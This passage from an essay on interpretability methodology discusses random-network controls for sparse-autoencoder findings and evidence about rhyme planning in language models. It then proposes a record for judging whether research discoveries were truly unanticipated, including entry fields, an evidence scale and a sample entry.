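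Their first example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. A flaw in a microscope can produce a flare or a blur, but not rows of detailed compartments, so the cells would have been real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. They also cite DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture, and the weights connecting curve detectors in the vision network InceptionV1. They argue that such patterns are convincing even when researchers have picked out the best ones.

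In terms of Bayes' rule, this is a claim that false alarms are extremely rare. If an artefact had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the pattern, one observation would raise the probability of a finding from a prior of 5% to 99.8%. One clear observation would be stronger evidence than several ordinary experiments, and it would hardly matter how surprising the finding was.

It is hard to know that the chance is so small. Olah and Jermyn warn that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network, look richly structured mainly because the original picture was. An observer has to rule out the input as the source of a pattern before attributing it to the network.

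### What random networks show

Researchers can test for this by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they ran the trained models with noise in place of each word's usual representation.

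For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe what activated each of 100 randomly chosen features. The language model then used each description to judge whether the right words were marked in new passages. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance.

So a feature that makes sense to a reader may reveal very little about what the network learned. One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that random weights preserve much of the structure already in language. If trained and random networks produce high scores equally often, a high score doesn't change the probability that a feature was learned, so a probability of 5% stays at 5%.

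However, the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise found very little similarity between how features relate to one another in trained models and in randomised ones. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores do not show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that they find nothing real.

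Some of the structure a researcher finds can also come from the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with autoencoders trained on the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. A feature that appears in one run and not the next may still describe something in the model, but it is weaker evidence of real structure than Hooke's cells were, because anyone with a decent microscope could see those.

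*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to other tools. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reviews evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends routinely testing findings against random networks but calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well.

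For the couplet, the existence of a "rabbit" feature is weak evidence of anything learned, since random networks also produce features for single words. The feature's activity at the line break, before the word had appeared, is stronger evidence, and the steering experiments are stronger still. An entirely random network would be a poor control for those experiments because it cannot write a couplet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks. If a version of the model that could write verse but not yet rhyme showed the same "rabbit" activity at the line break, that activity would probably have little to do with planning a rhyme.

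## What a credible record of unanticipated discoveries would contain

A finding can pass every comparison with random and partly trained networks even if half the field expected it. The dated notes, old texts and forecasts that could show whether anyone foresaw it are usually scattered or missing. A record that brought them together for many findings would let people check the claim that open-ended search finds things nobody would have thought to test for.

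No organisation has adopted the design proposed below. Each part addresses a weakness in the evidence on the couplet, emergent misalignment and the other cases. Others might reasonably set the thresholds differently.

### Every finding from a defined set

Record keepers should choose a set of papers or projects before they know the results, then enter every finding from that set, including the expected ones, so that readers can calculate what fraction of the findings were unanticipated.

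In an invented example, two teams each publish a list of six surprising findings. The lists look equally impressive, but the first team made 12 findings in all and the second made 600, so their surprise rates are 50% and 1%. Suppose outside forecasters had been 99% sure of the expected answer every time. Well-calibrated forecasters are wrong in about 1% of such cases, so they should expect about six surprises among 600 findings, and the second team's list isn't evidence that its method finds things experts can't foresee. Among 12 findings they should expect about 0.1 surprises, so the first team's six would mean the forecasters understood the subject far less well than they thought.

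The second method may still be worth using if each finding takes little work, since it produced just as many surprises. Anyone arguing that open-ended search does better than hypothesis testing needs the rate of surprises for both, so the set has to include projects of each kind.

Readers also cannot calculate a rate of unanticipated discoveries from Anthropic's three surprises among ten kinds of behaviour, because Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and do not say how many prompts they traced.

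Findings that the researchers expected need full entries too, because they may have surprised someone else. For example, Anthropic did not list Claude's shared features for several languages among the surprises it announced. But a reader of the announcement's LessWrong version had understood the research up to mid-2024 to show that models mostly work in English internally, translating the input into English and the output back out of it.

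Even a well-chosen set of findings can become less representative as some drop out. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a project that sampled 3,900 papers at random, found 1,500 eligible for replication, and completed replications of 164. Psychology's share rose from 24% of the papers to 35%, mainly because of which studies people were able and willing to repeat. People compiling a record of unanticipated discoveries would similarly be drawn to findings that are easy to turn into survey questions. They should publish how many findings reached each stage, including the entries they never finished.

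They also have to decide what counts as one finding, since the couplet result could count as one or five. In the replication project, 55% of claims held up, but only 49% did when each paper counted once. Someone outside the team should list the findings before anyone rates how surprising they are, and the record should give the rate both per finding and per paper.

### The fields of an entry

| Field | What goes in it | Reason |
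|---|---|---|
| Finding | Two or three statements, from broad to exact, fixed before anyone gathers the other evidence | Added detail can make anything look surprising |
| Date first seen | The day someone on the team first saw signs of it | Only expectations from before this date count |
| Expectation and its source | What named people expected, how strongly, and the dated words that show it | Memories and retellings change |
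| Earlier statements | Texts found for each level, their grades, and the search terms | Someone outside the team may have had the idea |
| Outside forecasts | The questions, the decoys and every answer | The team may not be typical of its field |
| Method | The tool, and what the researchers had to choose before using it | The argument about open-ended search depends on it |
| Simpler method | Whether a cheaper method could have found it, and whether anyone had reason to try | Otherwise a new tool may get credit for an easy finding |
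| Confirmation | Who tested which level, on which model, and what happened | A surprising result may be an error |

*Planning or Improvisation?* shows why the levels of description need to be set in advance. The paper splits the original steering result into three claims: steering works at only one position, this position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because the effective position could be the one just before the rhyme, as it was in nearly all of the paper's tests on small open models. An earlier paper by the same author called such a result a replication, although the result supported only the first claim.

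The atlas of replications kept by the open-research group FORRT is a good model for recording the source of an expectation. Wherever the atlas gives an outcome, it also shows the passage behind the label and where it appears in the paper, according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* If an entry quoted the couplet paper's "initially hypothesized" in this way, it would be harder for later writers to present that hypothesis as a firm prediction.

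The field for simpler methods should record both whether a simpler method could have found the result and whether anyone would have tried it. *What's the plan?* uses a method that doesn't need a transcoder, which, according to the paper, takes days to train on an expensive processor even for a modest model. The method averages a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, subtracts the average for another rhyme, and adds the difference, slightly enlarged, at a single token. The model's second line then tends to end in the new rhyme. But the couplet study inspired this work, so the paper shows that a simpler method could have found something similar, but not that anyone would have tried it without that study.

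A record needs more than a one-word label to describe whether a finding was confirmed. FORRT labels most replications successful, failed or mixed, but warns readers to treat these labels only as a starting point. A failed replication does not show that the original finding was false. Nor does a successful one confirm the original explanation, which matters especially here because steering can change a rhyme whether or not the model plans ahead.

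### A scale for the strength of the evidence

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Surprise asserted only | A statement by the researchers, made after the result |
| 2. Contrary expectation documented | A dated text from before the result in which named people expected something else |
| 3. Forecast in advance as unlikely | Sealed forecasts from outsiders who had not seen the result |
| 4. No earlier statement found | Step 3, and a search that turned up no argued conjecture, earlier result or full description at the same level |
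| 5. Confirmed independently | Step 4, and a successful test of the same level by people outside the team |

Each level of description gets its own step. Step 3 does not require step 2, because outsiders' forecasts do not depend on what the team expected. "Unlikely" needs a numerical threshold. A reasonable one is that the median forecaster gave the true result less than half the probability it would have if all options were equally likely, or about 8% with six options. A result that almost no forecaster listed unprompted would also qualify. A passing guess in an old forum thread does not rule out step 4, because people have made such guesses about most things.

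Confirmation comes last because false findings tend to pass the first four steps. People seldom predict or describe things that don't exist, so a false finding can easily look unanticipated.

A low step means that the evidence of surprise is weak, not that people expected the finding. If forecasters gave the result a 70% chance, or the search found a full description of it, the entry should read "anticipated" instead of giving a step. Emergent misalignment is a likely candidate for step 3 if respondents to the preregistered survey that Soligo and colleagues mention found the decoys clearly less surprising than the real results.

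### The entry for poem planning

This entry uses three levels of description:

- **A:** Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares for a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line.
- **B:** Features for candidate rhyme words are active at the line break and affect which rhyme it writes.
- **C:** Those features also shape the words in between, by promoting comparison phrases.

| Field | Poem planning |
|---|---|
| Date first seen | Unknown; published 27 March 2025 |
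| Expectation and its source | Improvisation, according to the paper and later accounts; no dated note or probability |
| Earlier statements | A: argued conjecture about ChatGPT, and an argued rejection. B: no full match; related work on paragraph breaks. C: an effect on earlier words considered and rejected; nothing on comparison phrases. The search was not blind |
| Outside forecasts | Unknown |
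| Method | Attribution graph traced back from "rabbit", using a transcoder with 30 million features, then steering |
| Simpler method | A and B: could have found much of it; whether anyone would have tried is unknown. C: could have found an effect on earlier words, but probably not the comparison features |
| Confirmation in Claude 3.5 Haiku | None outside Anthropic |
| Confirmation in other models | A: yes, in several. B: partly, in one. C: mixed for the effect on earlier words; unknown for comparison phrases |

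For level B, the best outside evidence comes from *Where's the Plan?*, which replaced a model's activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, 63% of Gemma-3-27B's second lines then took the new rhyme, but almost none did in the largest Qwen and Llama models tested. The swap moved everything stored at the line break, so it does not show that Gemma represented particular words in advance, as the "rabbit" and "habit" features suggest Claude did. A similar swap in *Planning or Improvisation?* changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline.

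The results for level C conflict. *What's the plan?* took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply the missing word. All 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had prepared for it to some extent, but this could also happen if a model chose its rhyme halfway through the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* set a harder test by steering Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme. The steered lines led up to the new rhyme hardly better than the original lines did. Emmanuel Ameisen co-wrote both this paper and the original study, so it isn't fully independent, although its negative result hardly suggests bias towards the original study.

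All three levels reach only step 1. A lab message or analysis plan from before the graph, if one survives, would raise whichever level it addressed to step 2. Step 3 would require forecasts from people who have not yet heard the result, and nobody can now collect such forecasts from the field as it was in 2024. The argued conjecture about ChatGPT rules out step 4 for level A. Levels B and C could in principle go further, but step 5 would require Anthropic to give outsiders access to the model and its transcoder.

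### Objections

The most obvious difficulty is the time required. Writing down an expectation takes minutes, while a fair survey, a blind search and an independent test can take weeks or months. The keepers could fill in the quick fields for every finding and the slow ones for a random sample. If they sampled 30 of 120 findings and six reached step 3, the rate for the whole set would probably lie between about 10% and 37%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a frequent source of surprises from one with a 1% rate, but not to rank two good methods.

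Researchers might also write down lower probabilities than they believe, to look surprised later. Scoring every prediction by its surprisal penalizes this. A team that privately gives a result a 60% chance but writes 10% should expect to score 2.05 bits, compared with 0.97 if it is honest (lower is better). Over 20 such predictions, the exaggeration adds about 22 bits to the team's expected score and makes the team look ignorant of its own subject. Some teams may not mind, because journals reward surprising results and few people reward good forecasts. Step 3 therefore relies on outsiders, who should be chosen by the keepers rather than the team.

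A team could look at the result before writing down its "expectation". To guard against this, the record could extend the pilot history in Vaccaro's template to attribution graphs, with the team reporting how many it had traced and whether early ones shaped its expectation. A dishonest team could still lie, but colleagues could compare its account with the lab's own files.

Forecasts are vague partly because of their wording, so forecasters can choose among options written at the entry's fixed levels, and blind judges can score any free-text answers. Some answers will still be ambiguous, and the rule for scoring them will affect the rate. The replication project in the social sciences got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures, even though it was comparing numbers. The keepers should therefore fix one rule in advance and publish the raw answers so that others can try another.

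Companies and academic teams have good reasons to keep results secret before publication. Decoys help, and a small panel could also agree to confidentiality. But a rival can still learn where to look from a question about what happens at a line break, and in a small field the best forecasters are often rivals. Secrecy after publication is harder to overcome. *What's the plan?* points out that nobody can independently reproduce the couplet findings, partly because the model is proprietary, so a company's most surprising discoveries could stay at step 4 indefinitely.

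The record need not restrict exploration, because researchers can start an entry when they notice something odd, without having predicted the discovery or justified the search that led to it. However, a researcher who has written down two likely mechanisms may look harder for those two, and a team that wants high surprise scores may pursue bizarre findings over useful ones. Randomly exempting some exploratory projects from writing down expectations would show whether writing them down changes what researchers find. It would not stop teams from favoring bizarre findings, because a surprise scale doesn't measure importance.

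### Models in other sciences, and who could keep the record

Trial registries show that many researchers will file their plans. Vaccaro reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, has over half a million entries, and that the Open Science Framework hosts more than 100,000 public registrations. Researchers have long been required to register clinical trials, so a record of surprises would probably also need some pressure from conferences or funders. The record would have to include probabilities as well as plans.

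FORRT's replication library is a better model for day-to-day upkeep. *Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists 4,406 original findings. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?*, the library has three researchers, four student assistants and more than 200 volunteers. The library omits statistical data, which lets it cover any subject and grow faster, so a new record should probably start with few required fields. But its findings are not a random sample of research, because somebody chose to repeat each one.

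The social-science replication project, part of the SCORE programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, started from a random sample. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE involved 865 researchers and ran from 2019 to 2026. Two groups of human forecasters predicted which findings would replicate with 76% and 78% accuracy, while none of three automated systems predicted this consistently. A record of surprises should therefore not rely on automated forecasts alone until someone has tested them on interpretability results.

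The Social Science Prediction Platform is the closest model for collecting forecasts. The Sloan Foundation (2025) has awarded $500,000 to expand the platform and connect it to research registries, partly to show which results are "truly surprising". This would link an early description of a study to forecasts from outsiders, both of which a record needs. But researchers choose whether to post a project, so the platform does not yet show how often results across a whole field are surprising.

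A laboratory could keep its own record most easily, since it has the messages and dates, but it would be judging its own discoveries. An annual meeting is a better place to start. The accepted papers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where *Where's the Plan?* appeared in 2026, already form a defined set. The workshop's organisers could ask authors to submit an expectation and a date with each paper. An outside group with experience of forecasting surveys could question a panel about a random sample of the papers that were not yet public. A third body, such as the Center for Open Science, could hold the sealed files.

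This arrangement would miss many of the findings people argue about most. Anthropic published the couplet study on its own website, and accepted papers exclude searches that found nothing. Companies would have to agree separately to enter each project when it begins, before anyone knows whether it will be worth publishing.
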